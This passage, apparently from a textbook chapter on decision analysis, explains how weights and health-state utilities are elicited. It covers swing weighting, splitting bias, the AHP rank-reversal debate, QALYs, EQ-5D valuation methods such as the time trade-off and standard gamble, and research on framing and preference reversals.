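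The trial does not show that the method is more accurate. Swing weighting picked the same car for 41 of the 42 people, so the failure in the example hardly ever occurred. The main difference was that swing weighting ranked the cheapest car above the next one up for six people. The next car cost $100 more and was one point better on style and one mile per gallon better on fuel. Monat counts these rankings as errors, but a person may reasonably prefer to keep the $100.

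The new method also has a range problem. The prices participants considered terrible ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. If two buyers both consider $18,000 excellent and give price the same weight, but one considers $22,000 terrible and the other $60,000, a dollar counts more than ten times as much in the first buyer's score. That may reflect a real difference between the buyers, or only how they understood "terrible". The analyst would have to ask a trade-off question to find out.

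### Splitting an objective

The shape of the value tree also affects the weights. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight trees that had the same three objectives but described them with three to six attributes. The more detailed parts of the tree received significantly more weight. The effect appeared with several methods, though it was somewhat weaker when the researchers inferred the weights from people's judgements of whole options.

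In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, Jacobi and Hobbs develop one explanation, which is that people start by giving every item the same weight and then adjust too little. With three objectives, each starts at a third. If the analyst splits one in two and lists all four items side by side, its two parts together start at a half.

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, point out that a bias in a group's average weights may not describe any one person, because averaging over many people pulls the weights towards equality. In an experiment, Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001), in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, found that splitting an objective could lower its weight as well as raise it, so the weights still depend on how somebody draws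 the tree. They suggest that people's numbers mainly reflect the order in which they rank the objectives, and only partly how much more they care about one than another.

This makes the advice to list many objectives riskier than it seems. A team that focuses on environmental effects may list six of them and only one objective for cost, and so give the environment more weight before anyone has discussed weights. The analyst can check for this by asking for the weight of the environment as a whole and comparing it with the sum of the six individual weights.

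### Keeney's list of mistakes

A value trade-off is the amount of one objective that makes up for a loss on another, such as the $0.56 million for a month. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, identifies twelve mistakes people make in setting them, including ignoring the range of possible consequences and making trade-offs between means instead of ends.

The first mistake is to be "conservative" by overstating an objective's value to be on the safe side. An official who values avoiding a month of delay at twice its real worth will overpay for speed and have less money for everything else. If the official is unsure of the figure, it is better to use the best estimate and test how much it would have to change to alter the decision.

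The second is to use a cut-off in place of a value judgement. Suppose the client in the construction example rejects every project that costs more than $8 million. This rule excludes a project that costs $8.1 million and finishes a year earlier than the best remaining one, even though the client values that year at $6.7 million and the project is only $0.1 million over the limit. Cut-offs save time when there are many options, but the analyst should check which options they removed.

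### The Analytic Hierarchy Process

The best-known rival to these methods is the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. The client compares objectives two at a time and says how much more important one is than the other, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme difference). The client then compares the options on each objective in the same way. A calculation turns the answers into weights and ratings and measures how consistent the answers are. In the original version, the options' ratings on each objective add up to 1.

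Valerie Belton and Tony Gear showed in 1983 that this last step can have a strange effect. In their example, three objectives have equal weight and the options have these relative strengths:

| Option | First objective | Second objective | Third objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing each number by its column total and averaging across each row gives scores of 0.45 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.08 for C, so B ranks first. Adding an exact copy of B as a fourth option changes the column totals, and the scores become 0.37 for A and 0.29 each for B and its copy. A now ranks above B, although we have learned nothing new about either.

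The decision analyst James Dyer argued in 1990 that the method's rankings are therefore arbitrary. He blamed the practice of asking how important an objective is without specifying how much the options differ on it, and he proposed correcting this with the scaling used in multiattribute utility theory.

Saaty and his supporters replied that the method has its own axioms and need not satisfy those of utility theory. They also argued that a reversal can be reasonable. For example, a shopper who slightly prefers one hat may switch to another after seeing that the shop has a stack of the first, because part of a hat's appeal is that it is unusual. For cases where copies should not matter, they offered a version that divides each rating by the highest rating instead of by the total. In the example, this version keeps B ahead of A with or without the copy.

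The hat example shows that context can matter, but a shopper who cares about rarity could list rarity as an objective. The example does not justify a formula that also penalises copies of a power station design. But the critics' own model is safe only if the weights change when the range does. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* points out that if the weights are fixed, the ranking depends on the choice of rating scale in all methods that use weighted averages, including Saaty's.

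In the London flats example, suppose a sixth flat comes on the market that is no better than the worst of the others on closeness, character and space, and so expensive that it triples the range of costs. Nobody would take it, but on the new cost scale flat 1 scores 67 instead of 0, and flat 2 scores 83 instead of 50. With the old weights, flat 1 now beats flat 2 by 81 to 77. Tripling the weight of cost relative to the other weights puts flat 2 back in front. A swing question prompts the client to make that change because it describes the new range, while a question about importance gives the client no reason to change the weights.

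## How are states of health given numbers?

A score for flats or power lines only has to work for one client and one list of options, but a health service has to compare treatments for arthritis, depression and cancer on the same scale, year after year. Health economists therefore fix two points on that scale by giving full health a utility of 1 and being dead a utility of 0.

### What a QALY is for

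Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) are years of life multiplied by the utility of the person's state of health. Two years at a utility of 0.5 count for as much as one year in full health. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether new treatments are worth their price by comparing their extra cost with the extra QALYs they provide (*EQ-5D-5L value set modular update*, 2026).

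Suppose patients with some disease live for five years at a utility of 0.6. Drug A gives them a sixth year in the same condition, while drug B doesn't lengthen their lives but raises their utility to 0.8. Each drug costs £15,000 more per patient than the present treatment. Drug A adds 0.6 QALYs, at £25,000 per QALY. Drug B adds 5 × 0.2 = 1 QALY, at £15,000, so it is the better buy. (Real analyses usually give later years less weight, which this example ignores.)

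Raising the utility of the disease from 0.6 to 0.7 reverses the ranking of the two drugs. Drug A then adds 0.7 QALYs, at about £21,400 each, and drug B adds 0.5, at £30,000 each.

In most drug trials, patients only fill in a questionnaire, and the utilities come from interviews with the general public. The most widely used questionnaire is the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, each dimension has five levels, from no problems (1) to extreme problems or being unable to do the activity (5). Five digits describe a state, one for each dimension, so 11111 is full health and 21111 is slight trouble with walking and no other problems. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 states, and each needs a utility.

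### The visual analogue scale

The simplest method is to ask people to mark a point on a line. In *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, a study of patients' views on two cancer operations, the line was 100 mm long and ran from "worst imaginable health" to "perfect health". Patients marked their own health and each state the researchers described with a cross.

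A cross at 60 mm on this line must be converted to the QALY scale, because the person may think that being dead is better than the worst imaginable health. If they put being dead at 20 mm, the state is worth (60 − 20)/(100 − 20) = 0.5. Other researchers avoid this step by drawing the line from death to perfect health, as in *Effect of adaptive abilities on utilities, direct or mediated by mental health?*.

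The task is easy to understand, but many researchers do not accept the scores as utilities because the task involves no risk. It also involves no sacrifice, so a person who puts a state at 50 mm has not said what they would give up to escape it.

### The standard gamble

The standard gamble, which the first section used for the loss of the voice, does ask people to take a risk. The cancer patients chose between living in a state for certain and taking a gamble that would lead to either perfect health or death within a week. The interviewer first offered a 100 per cent chance of perfect health, then a 0 per cent chance, and kept alternating between high and low chances until the patient could not choose. The chance of perfect health at that point, p, is the utility of the state. A patient who is indifferent at p = 0.85 would accept up to a 15 per cent risk of death for a cure.

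Small probabilities are hard to imagine, so interviewers use pictures. The cancer researchers used a "chance board", and the software in *Cognitive impairment and preferences for current health* showed a grid of 100 faces and blacked out one for each percentage point of risk. Many researchers consider the standard gamble the best of these methods because it follows directly from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

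### The time trade-off

The time trade-off replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. The respondent compares ten years in the state with a shorter time in full health, each followed by death. If the respondent considers T healthy years exactly as good as the ten years in the state, then 10v = T, so the state's value v is T/10. In an example from *Valuation of the EQ-5D-5L in Taiwan*, a person who equates five and a half healthy years with ten years in the state gives it a value of 0.55.

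Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues explain in *Time trade-off* (2013) that researchers generally prefer to approach T through a series of choices instead of asking for it directly. Interviewers commonly begin by offering a choice between ten years in full health and ten years in the state. Anyone who picks the second has probably misunderstood the question. Next they offer a choice between immediate death and ten years in the state, to find out whether the person considers the state better or worse than being dead. They then adjust the number of healthy years until the two lives seem equally good to the person.

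The calculation assumes that people would give up the same share of any lifespan, so someone who would give up four years out of ten would also give up eight out of twenty. Attema and colleagues report that the values often change with the length of time in the question, though not always in the same direction. Most EQ-5D surveys use ten years by convention, and that choice therefore affects the results.

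The question can also be hard to ask. Mai, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *An EQ-5D-5L Value Set for Vietnam*, tried it in Hanoi and found that talking to people directly about their own illness or death seemed insensitive. They told interviewers to ask instead how someone of the same age, sex and background would choose. This makes the interview easier, but the answers may reflect what people expect others to choose rather than their own preferences.

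### States worse than dead

Some people would rather die immediately than spend ten years in severe pain and unable to wash themselves. The ordinary time trade-off can't give such a state a value below 0, because nobody can live for a negative number of years.

The UK survey of the 1990s, which produced the values for the older three-level EQ-5D, used a separate question for states worse than death. People chose between immediate death and ten years of life, with x years in full health and the rest in the state. If someone finds the two options equally good, then x + (10 − x)v = 0, where v is the value of the state, so v = −x/(10 − x). If five healthy years make up for five years in the state, the value is −1. If it takes nine healthy years to make up for one, the value is −9, and if it takes nine and three-quarters to make up for three months, the value is −39. In an average, one such answer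 can outweigh those of dozens of people who consider the state tolerable. Researchers therefore compressed the negative values into a range from −1 to 0, using rules that *Introducing the composite time trade-off* (Janssen, Oppe and colleagues, 2013) calls arbitrary.

The composite time trade-off, which Janssen and colleagues introduced, deals with the problem by adding ten years of full health in front. Respondents start with the ordinary question. Those who would rather be dead than live in the state for ten years get a new pair of lives. One consists of ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state, and the other of T healthy years followed by death. At indifference, T = 10 + 10v, so:

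v = (T − 10)/10

A person who settles on T = 6 would give up four healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, so the state gets a value of −0.4.

The formula also covers states better than dead if we add ten healthy years to the start of both lives in the ordinary question. Someone who finds four healthy years as good as ten in the state then has T = 14, which gives a value of 0.4. T runs from 0 to 20 years, so the value runs from −1 to 1.

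Earlier versions had shown the extra years to everyone. The more healthy years people had to trade, the more they gave up, and in an online version many valued even mild states at 0. Janssen and colleagues tested the composite version in face-to-face interviews with 121 people in Rotterdam, who no longer valued the mild states at 0. Average values ranged from 0.946 for slight problems with walking (21111) to −0.104 for the most severe of the ten states (53555). Of those interviewed, 98 per cent said the instructions were clear, but 60 per cent found it difficult to decide exactly where the two lives became equal.

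The answers for the severe states clustered at 0 and −1, so few respondents gave answers near the average. A respondent who would rather die immediately than live ten healthy years followed by ten in the state has no more time to trade, so their answer is recorded as −1 however much worse they consider the state. Statisticians therefore usually treat −1 as "−1 or lower".

The method also assumes that the value of the bad years does not depend on the good years before them. This assumption fails for a person who would spend the healthy decade dreading the ill one, and for a person who would mind the illness less after using the healthy decade to raise their children.

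### Discrete choice experiments

In a discrete choice experiment, the respondent sees two states of health and says which is better. One might combine severe pain with normal walking, and the other slight pain with being unable to walk. The usual EQ-5D version mentions neither death nor how long the states last. Researchers estimate a score for each level of each dimension using a Bradley-Terry-type formula, in which the probability of choosing a state depends on the difference between the two states' scores.

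These scores rank the states and show how large the gaps between them are, but not where being dead belongs on the scale. Suppose the worst state scores 0, full health scores 6, and a state in between scores 4. If being dead would score 2, the middle state has a value of (4 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 0.5 and the worst state has −0.5. If being dead would score −2, the same two states have values of 0.75 and 0.25. Both versions predict the same choices between states of health, so no number of such choices can settle which is right, and other questions are needed to place being dead on the scale.

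In Vietnam, Mai and colleagues asked 1,200 people to value ten health states each, using the composite time trade-off, and to make seven choices between states. The time trade-off answers alone gave contradictory results, such as a slightly higher value for moderate problems with self-care than for slight ones. The choices gave a consistent order, so the researchers estimated one set of values from both kinds of data.

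They first removed ten pairs of very mild states, because almost everyone had made the same choice in some of them. Under the formula, the gap between two states' scores is almost three times as large when 95 per cent of people choose the same option as when 73 per cent do. But people can be nearly unanimous about a trivial difference because it is obvious which state is better.

### From 86 states to 3,125

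Nobody can value 3,125 states in an interview, so researchers ask about a small selection and calculate the values of the rest. *EQ-5D-5L value set for Norway* (Garratt, Stavem and colleagues, 2024) used interviews with 1,237 adults. Each adult valued one of ten sets of states with the composite time trade-off. Each set contained the worst state, one state with a single slight problem, and eight others, and together the sets covered 86 states. Each adult also made seven choices between pairs of states.

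They then fitted an additive model. A state starts at 1 and loses a certain amount for each problem. For each dimension there is one number for the loss at the worst level, and three more numbers give the share of that loss that slight, moderate and severe problems cause. These shares are 0.152, 0.317 and 0.775 for every dimension, so eight numbers generate the whole table of losses:

| Dimension | Slight | Moderate | Severe | Extreme or unable |
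|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0.031 | 0.065 | 0.159 | 0.205 |
| Self-care | 0.031 | 0.065 | 0.160 | 0.206 |
| Usual activities | 0.027 | 0.057 | 0.139 | 0.179 |
| Pain or discomfort | 0.059 | 0.124 | 0.303 | 0.391 |
| Anxiety or depression | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.366 | 0.472 |

State 15432, for example, describes someone with no problems walking, who is unable to wash or dress, and who has severe problems with usual activities, moderate pain and slight anxiety. The losses for these are 0, 0.206, 0.139, 0.124 and 0.072, and subtracting them from 1 leaves a value of 0.46. The worst state loses 1.453, so its value is −0.453. In total, 333 of the states (11 per cent) are valued as worse than dead.

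Each number in the last column is a swing weight, the value of moving one dimension from its worst level to its best. The weights add up to more than 1 because being dead is 0 on the scale and the worst state is below 0.

The researchers chose the eight numbers that made the 12,370 time trade-off answers and the 8,659 choices, taken together, most likely. They used the same eight numbers for both sets, with one more number to convert between the two scales. The choices help determine the relative sizes of the losses, but only the time trade-off answers determine where being dead falls on the scale.

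Eighty-six states are enough only because the model is additive. If severe pain lowers a state's value by the same amount whatever else is wrong, the interviews need to cover only a few varied combinations that include it, rather than all 625. Garratt and colleagues tested the model by leaving out some of the valued states and predicting them from the rest. The predictions were typically off by about 0.08. A model with a separate number for each of the 20 losses predicted slightly less well, so assuming common shares did not visibly worsen the predictions.

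It is harder to check whether the losses from separate health problems can simply be added together. Someone already in extreme pain may care little about also losing some mobility. In *UK valuation of EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2023) defend the additive model by arguing that they know of no evidence that interactions matter, and that estimating all of them would require valuing an unmanageable number of health states. The first argument is weak because most of the evidence comes from surveys whose designers chose the states in order to estimate an additive model.

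Countries that use the same questionnaire arrive at different values. In Sweden's value set, 5 per cent of health states are worse than dead, compared with 22 per cent in Denmark's. Garratt and colleagues think culture, income and health systems are more likely causes than the methods, because researchers interviewed people in much the same way in each country. But the Swedish researchers used only time trade-off answers, while the Danish researchers also used choices between health states, so the methods may explain some of the difference.

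Replacing one value set with another can change which treatments look affordable. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest UK set, which is based on 1,200 interviews about 102 states and uses only the time trade-off. The worst state has almost the same value as in the 1990s set, −0.57 against −0.59. But *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, a commentary from the health economics research group OHE, notes that the new values are higher on average and closer together, particularly for mild and moderate problems. A drug that keeps ill people alive gains from higher values, while one that only makes them feel better has less room to improve their score. This happened with drugs A and B when the utility of the disease rose from 0.6 to 0.7.

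According to NICE, applying the new set to past appraisals raised the cost per QALY of medicines that do not lengthen life by an average of 59 per cent. For a single medicine, a rise of that size means that its estimated benefit has fallen by 37 per cent, although its effect on patients is the same. NICE confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the set, Lamb (2026) reports in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, written for the drug industry's trade association.

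### A value set for each person

National surveys start with values for whole states and derive the weights from them. Decision consultants usually ask clients for the weights directly and add them up. The Online elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) method applies the consultants' approach to the EQ-5D and collects enough data from each respondent to build a value set for that person alone.

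In the survey, respondents first rate how much health a person with slight, moderate or severe problems has left, on a scale from 100 (no problems) to 0 (extreme problems). They then rank the worst levels of the five dimensions and give each dimension a swing weight, with 100 points for the top-ranked one.

*Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK* (Schneider, Devlin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a respondent who assigns 100 points to mobility, 60 to self-care, 45 to usual activities, 80 to pain and 70 to anxiety. The worst state therefore loses all 355 points. The respondent says that a person with slight problems has 90 per cent of their health left, so a state with a slight problem in one dimension loses a tenth of that dimension's points.

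To set the zero of the scale, which represents being dead, the survey asks whether the worst state is better or worse than being dead. If the respondent says it is worse, the software ranks all 3,125 states using the respondent's earlier answers and asks them to compare the middle one with being dead. Each reply halves the range of states left to search, and after six rounds the software is within 49 places of the state that is as good as being dead. The respondent in the example ends at 51255, which loses 100 + 0 + 4.5 + 80 + 70 = 254.5 points. Losing 254.5 points therefore lowers the value from 1 to 0, so the worst state, which loses 355 points, has a value of 1 − 355/254.5 = −0.39. Respondents who consider the worst state better than being dead instead mark its position on a line between being dead and having no health problems.

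Schneider and colleagues recruited 1,000 people in the UK through an online panel and could build value sets for 874 of them. The other 126 had skipped a necessary step. Half of the participants finished within eight minutes. Each person also chose between two states of health three times, and the researchers used these choices only to test the value sets. Neither state was the obvious choice, because each was better than the other in some respect.

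The personal value sets predicted 78.5 per cent of these choices. They were right more often when the person's values for the two options were far apart (82 per cent) than when they were close (68 per cent), as expected if the values reflect preferences. All three predictions were right for 52 per cent of people, compared with the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. People do not always repeat their choices, so perfect prediction is unrealistic. In an analysis of 16 other choice surveys that Schneider and colleagues cite, only about 70 per cent of respondents chose the same option when they saw a question again. A harder test would be whether a person's own value set predicts their choices better than the average one does, because most people agree on some questions.

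The test choices were all between states of health, so they checked the weights but not where being dead falls on the scale, which is what people differed on most. Thirty-nine per cent preferred the worst state to being dead, while the most extreme respondent valued the worst state at −9.42. A respondent gets a value that low by judging a fairly mild state to be as bad as being dead, which may be a sincere view or a misunderstanding of the question. The average for the worst state was −0.37, but a few such answers can shift an average considerably.

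Age, sex, education, income, religion, having children and experience of illness together accounted for only about 8 per cent of the differences between the personal value sets. Age accounted for the most, at 2.6 per cent, with older people tending to give states of ill health higher values.

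## Why do different questions give different values?

Health economists use the standard gamble and the time trade-off to measure the same thing, but the standard gamble usually gives higher values. Suppose a patient would accept at most a 20 per cent risk of death for a cure, or give up at most three of ten remaining years of life. The patient's state of health is then valued at 0.8 by the standard gamble and 0.7 by the time trade-off. A cure is worth 0.2 QALYs a year by the first method and 0.3 by the second, so a drug's estimated benefit would be 50 per cent larger with the time trade-off.

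The time trade-off treats every year of life as equally valuable, and the standard gamble does not. This difference can't fully explain the gap between their results, because similar conflicts appear in questions about money, where nobody trades years of life. Health economists long relied on this explanation, and it would be the only possible one if people followed expected utility.

### Asking for a chance or for a sum

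Howard's imaginary interviewee gave $40 a utility of 0.75 when asked what sum was as good as a given gamble, but 0.8 when asked what chance of winning would make a gamble as good as $40. In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) looked for the same inconsistency in real people.

Each person first answered one kind of question, and the researchers used the answer to build a question of the other kind. For example, someone who said that a sure $40 was as good as a 50 per cent chance of $100 would later be asked what chance of $100 was as good as a sure $40. The consistent answer is 50 per cent, even for people who distort probabilities, since someone who treats a 50 per cent chance as if it were 40 per cent should do so both times.

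The four groups covered both orders of questioning, for gains and for losses. Each group answered four linked pairs of questions, and in all 16 comparisons people were more cautious when they named a chance than when they named a sum. The difference was statistically significant in 14 of the comparisons.

Hershey and Schoemaker's explanation was that the question changes what people compare the outcomes with. Once a person thinks of the $40 as theirs, a gamble on $100 or nothing becomes a gamble on winning another $60 or losing $40. Most people dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size, so they demand a better chance of winning. When they name a sum instead, both outcomes of the gamble still look like gains. The researchers also examined random error, anchoring on the numbers in the question, regret and several other explanations, and found that each could produce some bias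 but not this pattern.

Hershey and Schoemaker rejected the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more once one owns it, as an explanation. Morrison (1998), in *The Endowment Effect and Expected Utility*, argues that they were wrong. A person who has to price a gamble starts out owning it, and so asks too much to give it up. On this account, the two questions distort the answer in opposite directions, and the person's real attitude to risk lies somewhere between. On Hershey and Schoemaker's account, the distortion comes from the question about chances. The 14 significant results don't show which account is right, because both predict a difference in that direction.

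*Certainty preference, random choice, and loss aversion* (Vieider, 2016) shows that careless answers can look like caution, so the whole effect could be noise. In an earlier study in Afghanistan, people worked down two lists of choices. The first list compared a rising chance of 450 afghanis with a sure 150. The second compared the same rising chance with a coin toss for 450 or 150. Suppose 450 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0. Someone who switches to the rising chance when it reaches p then gives 150 a utility of p in the first list and 2p − 1 in the second. A person who switches at 0.7 both times gets 0.7 and 0.4, and so seems far more cautious when a sure sum is on offer. In the study, 69 per cent of participants switched at the same point in both lists, perhaps because many simply picked a row.

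Vieider repeated the tasks with 1,089 people in rural India and added a new list, designed so that random switching would produce the opposite pattern. The opposite pattern appeared, so the supposed love of certainty was largely an effect of how the list converts a random answer into a utility. But when Vieider varied the sure sum instead of the chance, people again looked less cautious than when the sure sum was fixed. This difference fits Hershey and Schoemaker's explanation, and random choice does not account for it.

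### Four causes of the gap in health values

Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities...*, combines these findings with the older explanation. He considers four ways people depart from the assumptions behind the two questions and works out which way each one shifts the answers. In the examples below, the true utility of the state of health is 0.6 unless stated otherwise.

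The first reason is that utility for years of life can be curved. Suppose a person cares more about the near future, so that the first five of ten healthy years carry 60 per cent of the value of all ten. If this person considers ten years in a health state as good as five healthy years, the state's value is 0.6. The time trade-off formula divides five by ten and gives 0.5, which is too low. The standard gamble avoids this problem because the state and full health last equally long, so the value of the years cancels out.

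Probability weighting affects only the standard gamble, since the time trade-off involves no risk. People typically overweight probabilities below about 0.35 and underweight those above it. In Bleichrodt's example, a person is indifferent between staying in a health state and taking a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of full health, but treats that chance as if it were 55 per cent. The true utility of the state is then 0.55, while the standard formula gives 0.70. Most standard gamble answers are well above 0.35, so the bias is usually upward. For a state so bad that people would take a cure with a 20 per cent chance of success, the bias would be downward.

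Loss aversion raises the values from both the standard gamble and the time trade-off. In the standard gamble, a person who treats a health state worth 0.6 as their starting point can gain 0.4 by recovering or lose 0.6 by dying. Without loss aversion, they should be indifferent when the chance of recovery is 0.6, because 0.6 × 0.4 equals 0.4 × 0.6. If losses count double, the chance has to rise to 0.75, where 0.75 × 0.4 equals 0.25 × 1.2. In the time trade-off, the person loses years of life and gains better health, so loss aversion makes them give up fewer years and the measured value of the state is too high.

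Scale compatibility is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is measured in the units of the answer. The answer to a time trade-off is a number of years, so people become more reluctant to give up years, which again raises the value. The answer to a standard gamble is a probability, but the question contains three probabilities. Someone who focuses on the certainty of the state or the chance of death will demand better odds, while someone who focuses on the chance of full health will accept worse ones, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

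| Cause | Standard gamble value | Time trade-off value |
|---|---|---|
| Curved utility for years of life | No effect | Too low |
| Probability weighting | Usually too high | No effect |
| Loss aversion | Too high | Too high |
| Scale compatibility | Either way | Too high |

Loss aversion and scale compatibility have the same effect on the ordinary time trade-off, but reversing the question would separate their effects. Suppose the interviewer starts from six healthy years and asks how many years in the state would be as good. The person now gives up health to gain years. Loss aversion makes them ask for more than ten years, perhaps twelve, which lowers the value to 6/12 = 0.5. Scale compatibility makes each extra year count for more, so they might accept nine, which raises the value to 6/9 = 0.67.

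### When errors cancel

Bleichrodt cites several studies in which time trade-off values fitted people's preferences better than standard gamble values did. This could not happen if people obeyed von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, because the standard gamble, unlike the time trade-off, requires no assumption about how people value later years.

His analysis offers a reason. The standard gamble's biases mostly raise the value, while the time trade-off has one bias that lowers it and two that raise it, so they can offset each other. In the example, curvature lowered the person's answer from six healthy years to five. If loss aversion and scale compatibility make them ask for one more year, the answer returns to six and the value to 0.6, which is correct only because the biases happen to cancel. If six years carry 70 per cent of the value of ten, a researcher who then adjusted for curvature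 alone would wrongly change the value to 0.7.

An experiment by Bleichrodt and Magnus Johannesson supports this. Time trade-off values agreed best with people's own preferences when the researchers barely adjusted for people caring less about later years, although other studies show that people do care less about them. Bleichrodt treats the conclusion as tentative, and his theory gives the direction of each bias but not its size.

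In *Health Utility Bias*, Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin (2010) pooled studies of the different methods and found no support for the common view that rating scales, such as the visual analogue scale, give lower values than the time trade-off. They suggest that the biases in the time trade-off may largely cancel. This inference is indirect because, as they acknowledge, rating scales could have an unidentified bias of their own. Even if errors cancel in an average, they need not cancel for one person. For example, the time trade-off will overstate how much someone values a health state if they hate losses but value all years equally. This matters much more for a patient choosing an operation than for a national value set.

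The cancellation also depends on what people regard as a loss, which may depend on how long they already expected to live. For a 30-year-old who expects to reach 80, having only the usual ten years in a time trade-off is already a terrible loss, while a 95-year-old may see ten years as a gain. *Living up to expectations* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2020) asked people how long they expected to live, then described the ten years in the question as falling either before or after that age. When the years fell before it, people gave up fewer of them in the time trade-off. They also took less risk in the standard gamble, though this effect appeared in a young sample but not in an older one. Ten-year questions may therefore produce inflated values from most respondents and more accurate values from the very old.

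### The same facts in different words

An interviewer can change the starting point just by rewording the question. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 doctors to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many patients out of 100 would be alive at each stage, and others read how many would be dead.

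| | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Only 18 per cent of those who read the survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44 per cent of those who read the mortality figures. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) explain that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10 per cent to zero seems a bigger improvement than raising survival from 90 to 100 per cent. The effect was no smaller among experienced doctors than among patients.

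Surgery also became more attractive when McNeil and colleagues named the treatments instead of leaving them unidentified, and when they gave life expectancies instead of the chances of surviving to each stage. These two results are weaker evidence of irrationality, because a patient may reasonably consider the name of a treatment, and an average length of life leaves out when the deaths occur. But the number of survivors and the number of deaths give the same information, and no theory of rational choice allows a preference to depend on which one the doctor mentions.

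Tversky and Kahneman give another example, where the problem comes from asking about two decisions separately. They offered 150 people a sure gain of $240 or a 25 per cent chance of $1,000, and 84 per cent took the sure gain. The same people also chose between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000, and 87 per cent took the gamble. Together, the two popular answers amount to a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The two unpopular answers amount to a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether they win or lose. When people saw the combined versions, all of them picked the better one. Most elicitation interviews ask separate questions like these, and nobody sees what the answers add up to until the analyst combines them.

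### Choosing and pricing

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews preference reversals, in which people prefer one option when they choose between two and the other when they set prices. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one of the early experiments on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents. The safer bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average.

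People chose the two bets about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, those who had chosen the safer bet still asked more for the long shot 87 per cent of the time. This inconsistency can cost them money. Suppose someone prices the long shot at 12 chips and the safer bet at 8, but would rather have the safer bet. An experimenter can sell them the long shot for 12, swap it for the safer bet, and buy that back for 8. The person then has neither bet and four fewer chips. The researchers did this to some of the people who stuck to their answers.

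The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They listed 13 possible objections, including that people might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists, and designed their own experiments to address them. The reversals persisted in these experiments, and also when other economists raised the stakes and made one bet worth more on average than the other.

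To find the cause, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman also offered people a sum of money between their two prices, such as 10 chips in the example. A person who priced the long shot at 12 chips but takes 10 chips over it must have overpriced it. Between 40 and 50 per cent of responses were reversals. Overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds of these reversals, and circular preferences for only a tenth.

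Scale compatibility explains the overpricing, since a price is a sum of money and setting one draws attention to the size of the prize. Two further results support this. Reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of money. Reversals also occurred when no risk was involved, as when people compared $1,600 in a year and a half with $2,500 in five years. Seventy-four per cent chose the earlier payment, but 75 per cent put a higher price on the later one.

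Asking people to choose introduces its own bias. In a problem about road safety, 67 per cent of people chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled it in so that the two programmes were equally good. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic and his colleagues concluded that people give more weight to the more important feature when they choose, perhaps because "it saves more lives" is an easy reason to give, while filling in a number forces them to work out a trade-off.

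This matters for the EQ-5D because a time trade-off is a matching task of the second kind and a discrete choice experiment is a choosing task. Norway's researchers used a single set of weights to explain both kinds of answer. If people give their most important dimension more weight when they choose than when they match, no single set can explain both, and the estimated weights depend on how many answers of each kind the survey collects.

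### Do people have values to report?

These results leave open what an interviewer is measuring. People may have stable values that each question measures with a different error. Or they may often have no ready-made value for a complex or unfamiliar option, and construct one while answering. Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff, John Payne and their colleagues developed this second view, which Slovic illustrates with a baseball umpire who says balls and strikes "ain't nothing till I call them".

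On the first view, random error alone can't explain the reversals, because it would produce them in both directions, and most of them go one way. The errors would have to be systematic, and Mellers, Weber and colleagues offer such an account in *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*. In their research, people judged apartments either by choosing or by rating how attractive each one was, and their preferences reversed between the tasks. A change in strategy, or in the weight people gave each feature, could explain the reversals even if the underlying utilities stayed constant. So a reversal doesn't prove that people have no stable values. But an analyst needs the weights to work out how much rent a shorter journey is worth, and in one version of this account the weights change between tasks.

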